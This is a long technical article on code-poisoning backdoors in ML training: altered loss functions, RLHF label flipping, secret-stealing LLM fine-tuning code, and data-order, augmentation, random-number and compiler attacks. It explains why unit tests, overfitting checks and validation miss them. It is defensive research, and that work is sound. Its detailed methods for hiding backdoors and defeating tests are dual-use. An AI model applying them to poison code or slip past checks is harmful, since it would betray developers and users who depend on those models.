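An ordinary training step consists of one forward pass and one backward pass. According to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, the attack adds one forward pass for the triggered inputs and two backward passes to get the separate gradients from which it calculates the weights. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so an ordinary step takes about as long as 3 forward passes and an attacked step at least as long as 8. A run that attacked every full batch would therefore take more than two and a half times as long as usual, which few users would overlook.

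The attack reduces its overhead mainly through a convergence condition. The altered code first computes the ordinary loss and checks whether the model has nearly finished learning. If not, it returns that loss and does nothing else. When the ImageNet model was trained from scratch, the attack stayed off until the loss fell below 2. An untrained model with 1,000 classes starts with a loss near ln 1000, about 6.9, so most of the learning was over by then. In fine-tuning, the model is already good at the start, so the attack ran in every pass.

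The attack can start this late because the hidden task is usually much easier to learn than the main one. A model needs many passes through the data to learn to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object, but only a few to learn to answer "hen" whenever a fixed pattern appears. Multiplying digits or recognising faces is harder, so an attacker with a hidden task like these would presumably have to start earlier or accept a weaker backdoor.

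To set a fixed threshold, an attacker needs some idea of how low the loss will go, and the right value differs between tasks. The ten-class clothing classifier in PyTorch's tutorial starts with a loss of 2.298, so it would reach a threshold of 2 soon after training begins. A task whose loss never gets that low would never be attacked. For attackers who can't estimate the value, the paper proposes tracking how quickly the loss is falling and starting the attack when the curve flattens. The code can also attack only some of the batches.

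If the attack is active in the last tenth of the steps, the same rule of thumb gives an average of about 3.5 units per step instead of 3, which makes the run about 17% longer. A team that trains the same model every week on the same machines would see the slowdown, particularly if it coincided with a new version of the library. Someone who trains a model once, on rented hardware and with new data, has no earlier run to compare it with. Training times also vary for harmless reasons.

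Memory use may reveal the attack sooner. During a forward pass, the library stores intermediate results that it needs for the backward pass, and a second forward pass stores a second set. Many users choose the largest batch that fits on their graphics processor, so a sudden increase in memory use could stop a run with an out-of-memory error after hours of stable training, and the user would want to know why. The convergence condition makes such a failure look stranger, because an ordinary training loop doesn't need much more memory just because the loss has fallen.

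### How far the results carry

ResNet18 has fewer than 12 million weights, and the experiments were modest even for 2020. Language models with a thousand times as many weights are now common. Size alone probably doesn't protect a model, because a larger network has more capacity to learn a second task. Closer monitoring is a more serious obstacle for the attacker. Owners tend to watch speed and memory use more closely when a training run is longer and more expensive, and a laboratory that spends millions on a run would investigate a slowdown of a few percent.

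Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also left out the first step of a real attack. They put the altered code into their own copy of the transformers library, where it passed the unit tests, but didn't submit it to the maintainers, which would have raised obvious ethical problems. Their experiments therefore show what the code does once it is in a library, but provide very little evidence about how hard it is to get it there. Their paper proposes a defence that compares the structure of the loss computation with that of a trusted version.

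Wu and colleagues reimplemented the attack as one of the 20 in their benchmark, and one of their conditions for inclusion was that a method be easy to implement and reproduce. This is some evidence that the attack doesn't depend on details only its inventors knew. But they class it with attacks in which the attacker controls both the training process and the data, and they built the benchmark around images of 32 or 64 pixels a side. Their reimplementation confirms that the combined loss can plant a backdoor under those conditions, but it doesn't test whether an attacker can do so without seeing anything.

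A hidden task can also reduce accuracy much more than these experiments suggest. In *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*, the first version of the attack trained the model on the user's examples and synthetic ones that the code generated. The test error rose by 16.45% on average, and the attack identified only 52% of the training records at the paper's strict error rate. The paper attributes both problems to the difference between the two kinds of example, which interfered with how the model learned each. A redesigned version identified 99.8% of the records and cut the loss of accuracy by 70%. Across five datasets and 13 model designs, the final attack lowered accuracy by less than 1% on average.

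The triggered pictures in the blind attack differ from the user's pictures by only a few pixels. A hidden task on very different inputs would probably be harder to plant, and in a blind attack the attacker could not notice the failure and redesign the code.

### Extensions to language models

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the blind loss attack on a large language model under the original restrictions and with the original aim of making the model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. Two later attacks resemble it in different ways.

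In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) assume that an attacker controls a tool for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to earn a high reward. The compromised tool uses a classifier to find preference pairs on a chosen topic, in their case hate speech, and swaps the preferred and rejected answers. The reward model then learns to favor the kind of answer people rejected on that topic, and the language model learns to produce it.

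The tool alters labels and leaves the loss formula alone, but an altered loss function could have the same effect on the reward model. The model's loss on a pair of answers is −ln σ(r − r′), where r is the score of the preferred answer, r′ is the score of the rejected one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Swapping the labels exchanges r and r′, and an altered loss function could make the same exchange without changing the labels.

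When the tool flipped every pair on the topic, accuracy fell from 65.74% to 59.08% for a reward model based on the small language model DistilBERT, and from 66.65% to 63.36% for one based on GPT-2. With half of the pairs flipped, the GPT-2 model lost less than one percentage point. These drops are much larger than those in the blind attack's experiments, partly because hate speech is a common subject in such data rather than a rare trigger. However, even the clean models agree with people only about two times in three, so a user without a clean model for comparison might accept 63%.

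*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) is closer in method. The code that comes with a downloaded model adds a hidden loss while the user fine-tunes the model on private data. This loss trains the model to answer specially formatted queries with secrets from that data, such as passwords for online services. The queries work like a trigger, although the attacker wants the secret rather than a wrong answer. The attacker can't see the training run or the finished weights and only queries the model after it is deployed.

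The main experiments tested Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about three billion weights, on three tasks: writing code, answering medical questions and summarising emails. Because public datasets contain few real secrets, the researchers planted artificial ones, which made up about 0.37% of the text. The attack recovered 98% to 100% of them exactly. An earlier attack that works only through the downloaded model's weights recovered none. Scores on the user's tasks were 1% to 3% lower than after clean fine-tuning. On three larger models, with seven or eight billion weights, the effect ranged from a 1.8% gain to a 6% loss, with the largest loss on code written by Mistral-7B.

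The overhead was lower than the rough estimate for an unrestricted blind attack. Training took 13.8% longer and used 134 megabytes (0.55%) more memory. Secrets are rare in the text, so the hidden task processes far fewer examples than a backdoor that places its trigger in every input.

These results remove some of the doubt about model size, since a hidden loss worked in models several hundred times larger than ResNet18 with little damage to the main task. They also support the idea that a larger model has more capacity for a second task. When secrets made up 0.68% of the text, only 67% of them could be extracted from the three-billion-weight model, compared with 85% from a related model with eight billion weights. But the setting is easier for the attacker in one respect, because the victim has agreed to run code written by the model's publisher. The attacker doesn't have to get a change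 past the maintainers and tests of a widely used library.

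## Why each simple check still passes

A test can detect a fault only if the fault changes something that the test measures. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes a PyTorch library that runs up to 18 simple checks on a model and a single batch of data, typically in about a second. The first check is whether the model runs at all, and one of the last is whether it can memorise the batch. Gwardys designed them to help people writing a new model find their own mistakes. Such mistakes usually break some part of the training step, whereas a hidden loss term leaves every part working.

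### A worked example

Suppose a model gives the correct classes of two items probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. Their cross-entropy losses are −ln 0.8, or 0.223, and −ln 0.6, or 0.511, so the true mean loss is 0.367. Altered code now gives this loss a weight of 0.9 and mixes in a hidden term with a weight of 0.1. On the copies with the trigger, the model gives the attacker's label a probability of only 0.1, so the hidden loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.303. The code returns

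0.9 × 0.367 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.561.

The result changes as the model learns the hidden task, even if its predictions on the two ordinary items stay the same:

| Probability of the attacker's label | Hidden loss | Returned loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.561 | 0.367 |
| 0.693 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.331 | 0.367 |

Every returned value is plausible. Clean code would also return 0.561 for a slightly worse model that gave each correct class a probability of 0.57. Once the model has learned the hidden task, the returned loss is below the true one, so the model looks slightly better in the training log than it is. In the middle row the two losses happen to be equal, so the altered code returns exactly the right number, but its gradient still moves the model towards the attacker's task.

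### Running, shape and finite values

The weakest check is whether the code runs. It catches misspelt names, missing arguments and mismatched array sizes. The altered loss passes because it is valid code that runs the same model on inputs of the same size, and the attacker can fix any crash before submitting the code.

A shape test on the loss catches a few more mistakes, such as returning one loss per item because somebody forgot to average over the batch. The main loss and the hidden loss are both single numbers, so their weighted sum is too, and it passes the test. Gwardys's version of this check also requires the loss to be connected to the record of operations used to compute gradients. Developers sometimes break that connection by accident when they copy the loss into a new array. An attacker has to keep it intact, because the model couldn't learn anything from a disconnected loss,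 including the hidden task.

A finiteness check catches division by zero, the logarithm of zero and values too large for the number format. A weighted average of two finite losses lies between them, so it is also finite and passes the check.

One of Gwardys's checks warns the user if an untrained classifier with C classes has a loss far from ln C, which can happen when the starting weights are badly scaled. The altered code would still pass this check because an untrained model gives every class a probability of about 1/C whatever the input. The ordinary and hidden losses are therefore both close to ln C, and so is any weighted average of them. With ten classes, the altered code would return about 2.30 on the first batch, as clean code would, even if the hidden term were active from the start.

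### Gradients and parameter updates

The next check tests whether a gradient reaches every parameter. It catches layers that the model never uses and layers that a programming error has cut off from the loss. In the example, the altered gradient for each parameter is 0.9 times the main gradient plus 0.1 times the hidden one. The main gradient already reaches every parameter it should, so the check would fail only if the two terms cancelled exactly across a whole array.

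A test that parameters change after one optimiser step catches a learning rate of zero, an optimiser that lacks some of the layers, and an optimiser that belongs to a different copy of the model. It does not check what the loss measures. The altered loss still supplies a gradient for every parameter, so the optimiser changes them all and the test passes. Only a test that compared the updated parameters with their expected values could detect that they had moved in a slightly different direction.

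Gwardys also offers an optional check that compares the computed gradients with numerical estimates, made by changing a value slightly and measuring the effect on the result. This rules out errors in hand-written gradient code. If the attacker uses fixed weights, such as 0.9 and 0.1, the altered loss passes because the gradient is correct for the function that the code computes. The self-balancing weights in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack might not pass. Those weights depend on the model's parameters, but the gradient code treats them as constants, so the computed gradient would usually differ from a numerical estimate for the returned loss. This follows from the formulas, but their paper doesn't test it. To detect the attack, the check would also have to run while the hidden term was active.

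### Memorising a small batch

Passing an overfitting test rules out most faults that stop a model from learning. By default, Gwardys's version trains on one batch until the loss drops to 10% of its starting value. It fails if the loss becomes infinite or undefined, or doesn't fall at all. The test missed several kinds of faults that Gwardys inserted, because the loss still fell. In one, the model ignored its attention mask, the input that marks which positions to disregard.

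A model can still overfit a small batch when the code adds a hidden task. If the batch has four items, the altered code trains the model to memorise eight, four ordinary ones with their correct labels and four triggered copies with the attacker's labels. A network that can memorise four examples can usually memorise eight, and when it does, the losses on both the ordinary and hidden tasks approach zero.

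The overfitting test is better at catching a backdoor whose trigger fails than one whose trigger works. If the code failed to change the inputs, the model would see each item with two different labels. With loss weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the lowest combined loss it could reach would be −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.325. A ten-class model starts near 2.303 and needs to reach 0.230 to pass, so it would fail the test.

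An overfitting test drives the loss towards zero, so it will often activate a hidden term that stays off until the loss is low. If the term switches on at a loss of 0.3 while the model still gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.1, the returned loss jumps from about 0.30 to 0.50 on that step. Somebody looking at the loss curve might notice the jump, but an assertion about the final loss would pass once the model had learned both the intended task and the attacker's.

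### Normal validation accuracy

Measuring accuracy on held-out data detects faults that make the model noticeably worse at the main task, including some that an overfitting test misses. For example, a model can memorise a batch whose labels are all wrong, but it will do badly on new data. A backdoored model passes this check because it does the main task about as well as a clean one.

Ordinary variation between training runs can easily hide a small drop in accuracy. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured how a reduced version of the attack affected accuracy, clean film-review models scored between 90.7% and 91.4% and attacked ones between 90.4% and 91.2%, so the ranges mostly overlapped. If accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a tester would need about 35 clean runs and 35 attacked runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 0.2 points at the usual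 5% significance level.

### The loss on a fixed batch

The strongest of the simple checks computes the loss on a fixed batch with a fixed model and compares it with a stored value. It detects any change that moves the loss on that batch by more than the tolerance. In the worked example, the stored value is 0.367 and the altered code returns 0.561, so the test fails.

A hidden term changes the loss by its weight times the difference between the hidden loss and the main loss, here 0.1 × 1.936, or 0.194. At this loss value, a test with the tolerance that Transformers uses for its inference tests would allow an error of about 0.00014, so it would detect a hidden term with a weight as small as 0.00007. A test with a tolerance of 0.2 would allow an error of 0.561, so the change of 0.194 would pass.

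Even a strict value test passes if the hidden term isn't active on the test batch. Suppose the altered code computes the ordinary loss and adds the hidden term only when that loss is below 0.3. The test batch has a loss of 0.367, so the code returns exactly that value.

A second test batch would catch this case. If the model gives the correct classes probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, the true loss is 0.078, the hidden term switches on, and the returned value is wrong. But an attacker who can read the tests can choose a different condition, such as waiting for the loss curve to flatten. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code for this condition uses the last 100 losses, so a test that computes a single loss is little evidence of how the code behaves after hundreds of steps.

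### Three reasons for a pass

Most of the checks pass because they test properties that clean and altered code share, such as returning a finite number, supplying gradients and reducing the loss. Adding more test data doesn't help, since the altered code returns the right shape for every batch. The developer has to assert something that is true only of the clean code, such as that the loss has the correct value.

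Even a strong assertion doesn't help if the test never runs the altered branch. Fast tests mostly use small models with random weights, whose loss is near ln C, where C is the number of classes. With eight or more classes, that loss is above 2, and the ImageNet attack started only when the loss fell below 2. A test that stops after one or two steps will not reach that point. A coverage report, which lists the lines that tests execute, would show that no test had run the hidden branch, but not whether any test had checked the results of the lines that did run.

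Tests on the finished model have a different problem. Their inputs don't contain the trigger, and the model's answers on those inputs are correct, so a stricter assertion wouldn't help. Guessing the trigger is impractical. The pixel pattern in the ImageNet experiments had nine pixels, and there are more than 10³⁶ ways to choose nine pixels from an image of the size used there, before considering their colours. Tests of the loss code don't need to supply the trigger, because the altered code adds it. A value test on ordinary inputs can therefore expose the hidden term if the term is active.

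Experiments support only some of these conclusions. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured accuracy on the main task and found that a copy of Transformers with their altered code passed all of the library's unit tests. But they altered only one class, which classifies text with a model called RoBERTa, so most of the tests probably didn't run the changed lines. Their published code also delays the attack until a condition is met, and they don't report whether any test met it. The tests may have passed because their assertions were weak, because they never ran the attack code, or both. The suite also didn't yet include the overfitting test.

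The other conclusions are deductions from the formula for the combined loss. The deduction is simple arithmetic for the shape and finite-value checks. It is least certain for the overfitting test, where the outcome depends on model size, the number of steps and the threshold. Gwardys's evaluation doesn't settle the question, because none of its 17 kinds of fault adds a term to the loss. Of the two that alter the loss directly, one disconnects it from the gradient code and the other leaves it as a list. Running the altered Transformers code through the current test suite could resolve much of the uncertainty.

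### Why training results are hard to reproduce

Developers could store the correct result of a short training run and compare every later version's result with it. They rarely do, mainly because the same code can give different results on different runs.

Part of the difference comes from rounding. Computers usually train models with single-precision numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice leaves the total unchanged. Adding the two 1s first and then adding the 2 gives 16,777,218, so the result of a sum depends on its order. A graphics processor splits a long sum between many threads, and the order in which it combines their results can vary. Each error is tiny, but the next training step starts from slightly different weights, so the differences can grow.

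Processors also differ in the methods and number formats they use. Some Nvidia processors speed up certain calculations with a format called TF32, which keeps fewer digits. Gwardys's library checks that one picture's result doesn't depend on the other pictures in the batch. This check raised a false alarm on a model called LowFormer because TF32 rounding had made the results differ by 0.00017 of the size of the output. The difference disappeared without TF32, so Gwardys changed the check to repeat such comparisons without it. This removed the false alarm, but the check also stopped reporting failures for three inserted faults whose effects were about as small as the rounding.

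A tiny numerical difference can also have a large effect if it changes which part of a model is used. In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called the router selects the sub-network that handles each word. Hugging Face warns contributors to Transformers that small numerical differences can change the router's selection and therefore the output, and recommends a more stable setting for tests. The library stores separate expected values for different graphics processors, which makes exact comparisons possible, but someone has to produce and maintain each value.

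The largest source of variation is deliberate randomness. Training code usually sets the starting weights and the order of the examples at random. A developer can make these choices repeatable by setting a seed, the number from which a program generates its sequence of random numbers. But if a later change makes the program draw one extra random number, the draws that follow will differ, and a test that compares the output with a stored result can fail even though the new code is correct.

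Simple property checks rarely give different results on different processors. Gwardys ran 135 combinations of a model and an inserted fault, each on both an ordinary processor and a graphics processor. No combination failed on one and passed on the other, and four differed only in a warning. This consistency makes such checks attractive to maintainers, who have to investigate every failure.

Randomness and hardware differences explain why tests don't compare training results with stored ones, but not why they don't check the loss itself. With a fixed model, fixed inputs and no random steps, rounding should change a loss of 0.367 only around the sixth or seventh digit, while the hidden term in the example changes the first. A test with a tolerance of 0.0001 should therefore allow for rounding and still catch the hidden term.

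### Flaky tests and looser thresholds

A test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code is called flaky. In *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications*, Dutta, Shi and colleagues (2020) searched 345 projects that depend on PyTorch or one of three frameworks for probabilistic models. They found 75 bug reports and code changes about flaky tests. Randomness in the algorithm caused the flakiness in 45 of them, most often during training. Only five involved floating-point calculations, and one involved hardware. Hardware may matter more than these counts suggest, because differences between machines don't show up when a project always runs its tests on the same kind of machine.

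The most common fix, in 15 cases, was to loosen the threshold. Developers set a seed in 12 cases, removed or disabled the test in 10, and in another 10 marked it as flaky so that the system reruns it if it fails. Only nine fixes changed the code under test. Many of these decisions were probably right, since a test that fails at random wastes time and leads people to ignore failures. But a looser threshold, like the one in Transformers' overfitting test, also lets more wrong results pass.

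A test may need a loose threshold to pass reliably. Developers usually choose thresholds by intuition, but *FLEX* (Dutta, Shi and Misailovic, 2021) estimates them from repeated runs. One test in pyPESTO, a library for fitting models to data, passed if the distance between a computed distribution and the correct one was below 0.1. It failed in 17 of 500 runs, although nothing was wrong with the code. Passing 99.9% of the time required a threshold of 0.2, and the library's developers accepted the change. The test now accepts results up to twice as far from the correct distribution.

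Other thresholds are looser than randomness requires. *FASER* (Xia, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) examined 87 tests from 22 projects and found that 23 could have stricter thresholds and still pass more than 99% of the time. One of these tests runs an attack that tries to change a classifier's answers, and passes if fewer than half of the answers stay the same. Xia and colleagues changed a minus sign to a plus in the attack's code, which made the attack start from the wrong place and work less well. The share of unchanged answers still stayed below 0.5, so the test passed. A threshold of 0.29 would catch more such faults without making the test flaky. *FASER* found no useful way to tighten the thresholds of the other 64 tests.

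Fixing the random seed allows much stricter tests. In PySyft, a library for training on private data, one test trained a small network and asserted that the loss had fallen after six passes. Rounding differences sometimes made it fail. The developers set the seed to 42, reduced the training to two passes and asserted that the final loss was exactly 0.18085284531116486. Such a test would catch almost any change to the loss calculation that took effect in those two passes.

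Researchers who study flaky tests are nevertheless wary of seeds. In *To Seed or Not to Seed?*, Dutta, Arunachalam and Misailovic (2022) found 461 tests in 114 projects that fail without their seeds. They call seeds a workaround, because a test that always uses the same random sequence can miss a bug that appears only with another. Such a test can also break after a harmless change. *Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks* (2025) still lists random batches, random starting weights and parallel computation on GPUs as causes of flakiness in automatically generated assertions.

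The argument for seeds is stronger when the goal is to detect poisoned code. A test that breaks after almost any change to the calculation is inconvenient for maintainers, but it forces them to look at each change. The developers of PsyNeuLink, a Princeton project, had already updated the expected value in one test several times because the sequence of random numbers had changed. When the team behind the 2020 study offered a wider tolerance, the developers declined because they wanted to examine every failure. If they decide the code is correct, they store the new value.

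Comparing a result with a stored expected value protects a library only if somebody investigates why the result changed. An attacker can update the expected value in the same change as the poisoned code, with a note that the random numbers now come in a different order, and the change will look like another routine update.

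## Other parts of a training step that can be altered unnoticed

Strict value tests would make an attack on the loss much harder, but the loss is only one part of a training step. Before computing the loss, the code chooses which examples to use and often alters them at random. After training, a compiler may translate the model into faster code. Researchers have planted backdoors at each of these points while the loss function worked correctly.

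### The order of the examples

Training code normally shuffles the dataset, divides it into batches, trains on each batch once and then shuffles again. Each pass through the dataset is an epoch, and training on randomly chosen batches is usually called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The gradient from a single batch is only a rough estimate of the gradient for the whole dataset, but the errors tend to cancel because the examples are chosen at random. The attack in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) removes that randomness. Its code leaves the pictures and labels unchanged and only controls which genuine examples the model trains on, and when.

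To plant a backdoor, the code builds a batch of pictures with the trigger and the attacker's label. It computes this batch's gradient g* but doesn't train the model on the batch. It then draws batches of genuine examples and trains on the one whose gradient g makes ‖g* − g‖ smallest. The optimiser works only with gradients, so this moves the weights in roughly the direction that the poisoned batch would have. Shumailov and colleagues compared 300 random batches each time.

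In the harder version of the attack, the code has no access to the model, which is usual for a data loader. It trains its own model on the same batches and uses that model's gradients instead.

The backdoor experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. At best, the model gave the attacker's answer on 91% of pictures with the trigger when the attacker had direct access to the model, and on 68% when the attacker used a substitute model. Openly poisoned data reached more than 99%, and chance is about 10%. The results varied widely with the class the attacker chose. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 78.5% with direct access, against 79.6% for clean training, and 81.5% with a substitute model, against 81.7% for clean training.

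These figures are for a conspicuous trigger, a flag-like pattern across the whole picture. A trigger of nine white lines succeeded at most 18% of the time with a substitute model. The attack code also chose the last batches of the run, so further normal training might have weakened the backdoor. Still, most models needed only three to five chosen batches to learn it.

Every simple check discussed so far should pass. The batches have the right shape, the loss has the correct value, every parameter receives a gradient, and the dataset would still match its checksum. Counting how often each example appears in an epoch could catch the backdoor, because the attack has to repeat some examples and leave out others.

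An attacker can reorder the training data and still pass the counting test by using every example exactly once, but the measured effect is lower accuracy rather than a backdoor. When Shumailov and colleagues rearranged examples among batches according to their loss, the best CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 90.5% to about 31% or less, which any user would notice. A brief attack is easier to miss. Reordering only whole batches, and only in the tenth epoch, still left a model about three percentage points less accurate at epoch 100.

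### Data augmentation

Code that trains image models usually flips, rotates, blurs or otherwise alters copies of the pictures so that the models learn to ignore such differences. This is called data augmentation, and many users import the code for it from a library. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) presents three kinds of malicious augmentation code. The code changes examples only on their way to the model, so the original dataset stays clean.

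The simplest kind applies a transformation, such as a 45-degree rotation, to some of the pictures and gives them all the same label. The model learns to assign that label to rotated pictures, so anyone can trigger the backdoor by tilting the camera. The other two kinds don't change the labels. One uses a generative network to create new pictures, and the other uses AugMix, a published method that blends several transformations with random strengths.

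| Malicious augmentation | Dataset | Accuracy on ordinary pictures, clean → backdoored | Success with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, label changed | CIFAR-10 | 94.4% → 94.7% | 100% |
| Blur, label changed | CIFAR-10 | 94.4% → 94.4% | 100% |
| Vertical flip, label changed | CIFAR-10 | 94.4% → 92.5% | 99% |
| Generative network | Handwritten digits | 99.3% → 83.3% | 99.7% |
| AugMix | CIFAR-10 | 83.8% → 79.1% | 96% |

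Rotation and blur barely reduce accuracy, but the changed labels make the attack easier to detect. TRL's test of its data collator checks for exact labels, and a similar test of augmentation code could catch the changes. It would need a fair number of examples, because the code changes only a random share. If that share were one in ten, a test with two examples would miss the change 81% of the time. Comparing labels helps less with CutMix, a legitimate method that pastes part of one picture into another and mixes their labels. Rance and colleagues also used CutMix as a trigger, with 99% success on CIFAR-10 and no loss of accuracy.

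The backdoor is in the generative network's weights, so a reader of the code would find nothing wrong. But the network lowered accuracy by 16 to 58 percentage points across the settings tested, which ordinary validation would reveal.

The AugMix version reuses the gradient-matching idea from the attack on data order. It adjusts the strengths of the transformations until a batch of correctly labelled pictures produces nearly the same gradient as a poisoned batch. The genuine AugMix could have produced each of these pictures, so no test of a single picture or label would expose the attack. However, accuracy fell by four to five points, the search took a noticeable time, and a reviewer could find the search code. The substitute model also had the same architecture as the victim's, which a real attacker could not count on.

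### Random numbers

Shuffling, augmentation and the starting weights all depend on a random number generator. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, altered the generator. Their experiment corrupts a safety measurement on a finished model rather than training, but the measurement relies on the same kind of library code.

The measurement, randomised smoothing, estimates how much an input can change before a classifier's answer changes. The code adds random noise to the input thousands of times and finds the share p of noisy copies that receive the most common answer. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the answer is safe against any change smaller than the radius

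R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. (In practice, the code uses a cautious lower estimate of p.) With σ = 0.25, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.32, and a share of 99% gives 0.58. Noise with the wrong distribution can raise p, and the formula then promises more safety than the classifier has.

Dahiya and colleagues changed one function in the default random-number generator of NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays. The most effective change made all the noise positive. Among the CIFAR-10 pictures they tested, the radius reached as much as 81 times its correct value, but it more than doubled for only 18% of the pictures and shrank for 24%. The classifier's accuracy hardly changed, so an accuracy check would pass.

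According to the paper's abstract, NIST's randomness tests fail to detect the attack, but in the detailed results, three of those tests detected every altered generator, including the one behind the figure of 81, when given a million random bits per test. The two subtlest versions escaped those three tests only on samples of up to about 100,000 bits, and they overstated the radius by at most 18 and 6 times. But NIST's recommended minimum for these tests is 100 bits, so a tester could follow the guidance and miss both. A failed test doesn't prove tampering either, since Python's default generator failed nearly all of them unaltered.

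An exact test would work better here than a statistical one. The generator's raw output is integers, so rounding can't affect it, and a library's test suite could fix the seed and compare the first thousand integers with published values. That should catch all of these altered versions, because they start changing the sequence almost at once, but an attacker could delay the change until after the first thousand.

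### Training code that exposes its training data

The attack in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* alters both the loss and the model's structure so that the model reveals whose records it was trained on. If everyone in the dataset has a particular disease, for example, this also reveals that those people have it.

For each training record, the altered code computes a fingerprint and uses it to seed an image of random noise. It then trains the model on the noise image as well as the real one. Noise has no features that a model could generalise from, so the model has to memorise it. Later, an attacker who has a copy of someone's record can recreate the matching noise image and submit it to the model. A very confident prediction means the record was in the training data.

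The first version of this attack worked poorly because real pictures and synthetic noise pictures interfered with each other in the model's normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network using averages from the training data. The redesigned code therefore adds a second set of these layers for the noise pictures. The model switches to this set automatically when a picture has the unusual average and spread of the noise.

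The redesigned attack found nearly every training record while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other records. Accuracy fell by at most 2.9 points on any of the five datasets.

Careful users may also run a privacy audit, which submits the real records to the model and measures how many it reveals. At the same rate of false alarms, the audit identified 12.9% of the records in the poisoned models and 13.0% in clean ones. It misses the leak because the auditor doesn't have the secret inputs, which is much the same reason that validation accuracy misses a backdoor. In one test, the altered code also included a genuine privacy defence. The audit then identified only 1.7% of the records, but the attacker could still identify 99.7%.

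The attack has practical limits. The attacker needs an exact copy of a record, because any difference produces a different noise picture. In a model without normalisation layers, the attack found only 48% of the records. The attack also nearly doubled the training time, from 85 to 165 minutes. Replacing 30% of the real examples with noise in each step, instead of adding noise to all of them, cut the time to 108 minutes but lowered accuracy by 1.1%.

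Most functionality tests would still pass because the extra layers produce outputs of the right shape, the model learns, and its parameters change. A test that compared the model's full list of parameters with a stored list would detect the added layers, even though they add only 0.15% more parameters.

### Compilers

A compiler can add a backdoor after someone has checked the training code, the data and the finished weights. Machine-learning compilers translate a trained model into code that runs quickly on a particular processor. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified TVM, a widely used machine-learning compiler. Their version adds a small component that replaces the model's answer with the attacker's when the input contains a trigger.

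In text, the trigger can be the spacing between repeated uses of a common word such as "and". The example in the paper has seven gaps of up to nine words or word pieces each, which allows 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, combinations. A search of Wikipedia found no passage containing the chosen combination. In pictures, the trigger is a pattern of barely visible changes in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels.

The backdoor worked every time and had no effect on ordinary inputs. A user who compares the compiled model with the original on test data will therefore find no suspicious difference, even with a stricter tolerance. When Clifford and colleagues translated the compiled program back into readable code, they found about 600 extra lines in a function of 12,000. They think an inspector could find them only by knowing what to look for. Running the model a second time with slight noise on the input would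 disrupt this trigger, but that doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a more robust trigger.

An attacker could get malicious code into an open-source compiler by contributing support for a new processor, much as the attacker on a training library submits an altered loss. Compilers can also speed up training, and Clifford and colleagues point out that this gives attackers more ways to attack, though they don't test any such attacks.

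*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with a compiler that has not been tampered with. Compilers merge and reorder arithmetic operations, which changes the rounding. Chen and colleagues measured output differences of less than a millionth in ordinary models, and the predicted class was the same on every input they sampled.

An attacker who publishes a model can exploit these small differences. The attacker places a threshold inside the network so that, when the trigger is present, most of the relevant values fall just below it in the original model and just above it in the compiled one. The attacker then trains the later layers to give the chosen answer whenever the values cross the threshold. In tests on six models, three compilers and two kinds of processor, the trigger had no effect before compilation and always worked afterwards.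 Four published backdoor detectors flagged none of the original models. Some detectors can't be run on the compiled version, because they need gradients and compilers usually strip out the code that computes them.

This attacker tampers with the weights, so the attack does not affect people who train their own models with clean code. But the result undermines the assumption that testing a model before compilation is enough. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations* (2026) studies the same danger in language models, where the trigger stays harmless until the user turns on an ordinary speed-up, such as storing the weights as 8-bit integers.

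### The ByteDance case

All of these attacks are laboratory demonstrations. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* acknowledges that its researchers know of no code-poisoning study that has carried out its attack in the real world. The closest reported real case is sabotage by an insider at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

ByteDance says it dismissed a doctoral intern in August 2024 for tampering with the code of an internal model-training project in June and July (TechNode, 2024). The company says the intern did so out of dissatisfaction with how it allocated resources, and that this disrupted a research project in its commercialisation technology team but no official projects or other business.

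Rumours on Chinese social media went much further. Fortune (2024) describes posts claiming that the intern had injected code into a cluster of graphics processors and caused up to $10 million in damage. Other posts claimed that the intern attended meetings about the problem while pretending to know nothing. ByteDance rejected the rumours of losses involving millions of dollars and thousands of processors, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*.

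The company sued the former intern in a Beijing district court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) notes that it is unusual for a company in China to sue an intern, and to seek so much money. No verdict seems to have been reported, so the company's account remains an allegation.

Nothing in these reports suggests a backdoor. The intern allegedly disrupted training from inside the company, not through a public library, and the reports don't explain which part of the code changed or how anyone found out. If ByteDance's dates are right, the tampering spanned parts of two months, even though sabotage, unlike a backdoor, makes results visibly worse.

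## How many faults simple checks catch

Researchers have measured how often simple checks catch accidental faults, but no comparable count seems to exist for poisoned code. Studies of accidental faults usually use mutation analysis, in which a researcher inserts a known fault into a working program, runs the test and records whether the test fails. Repeating this with many programs and faults gives a detection rate.

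### Inserted faults

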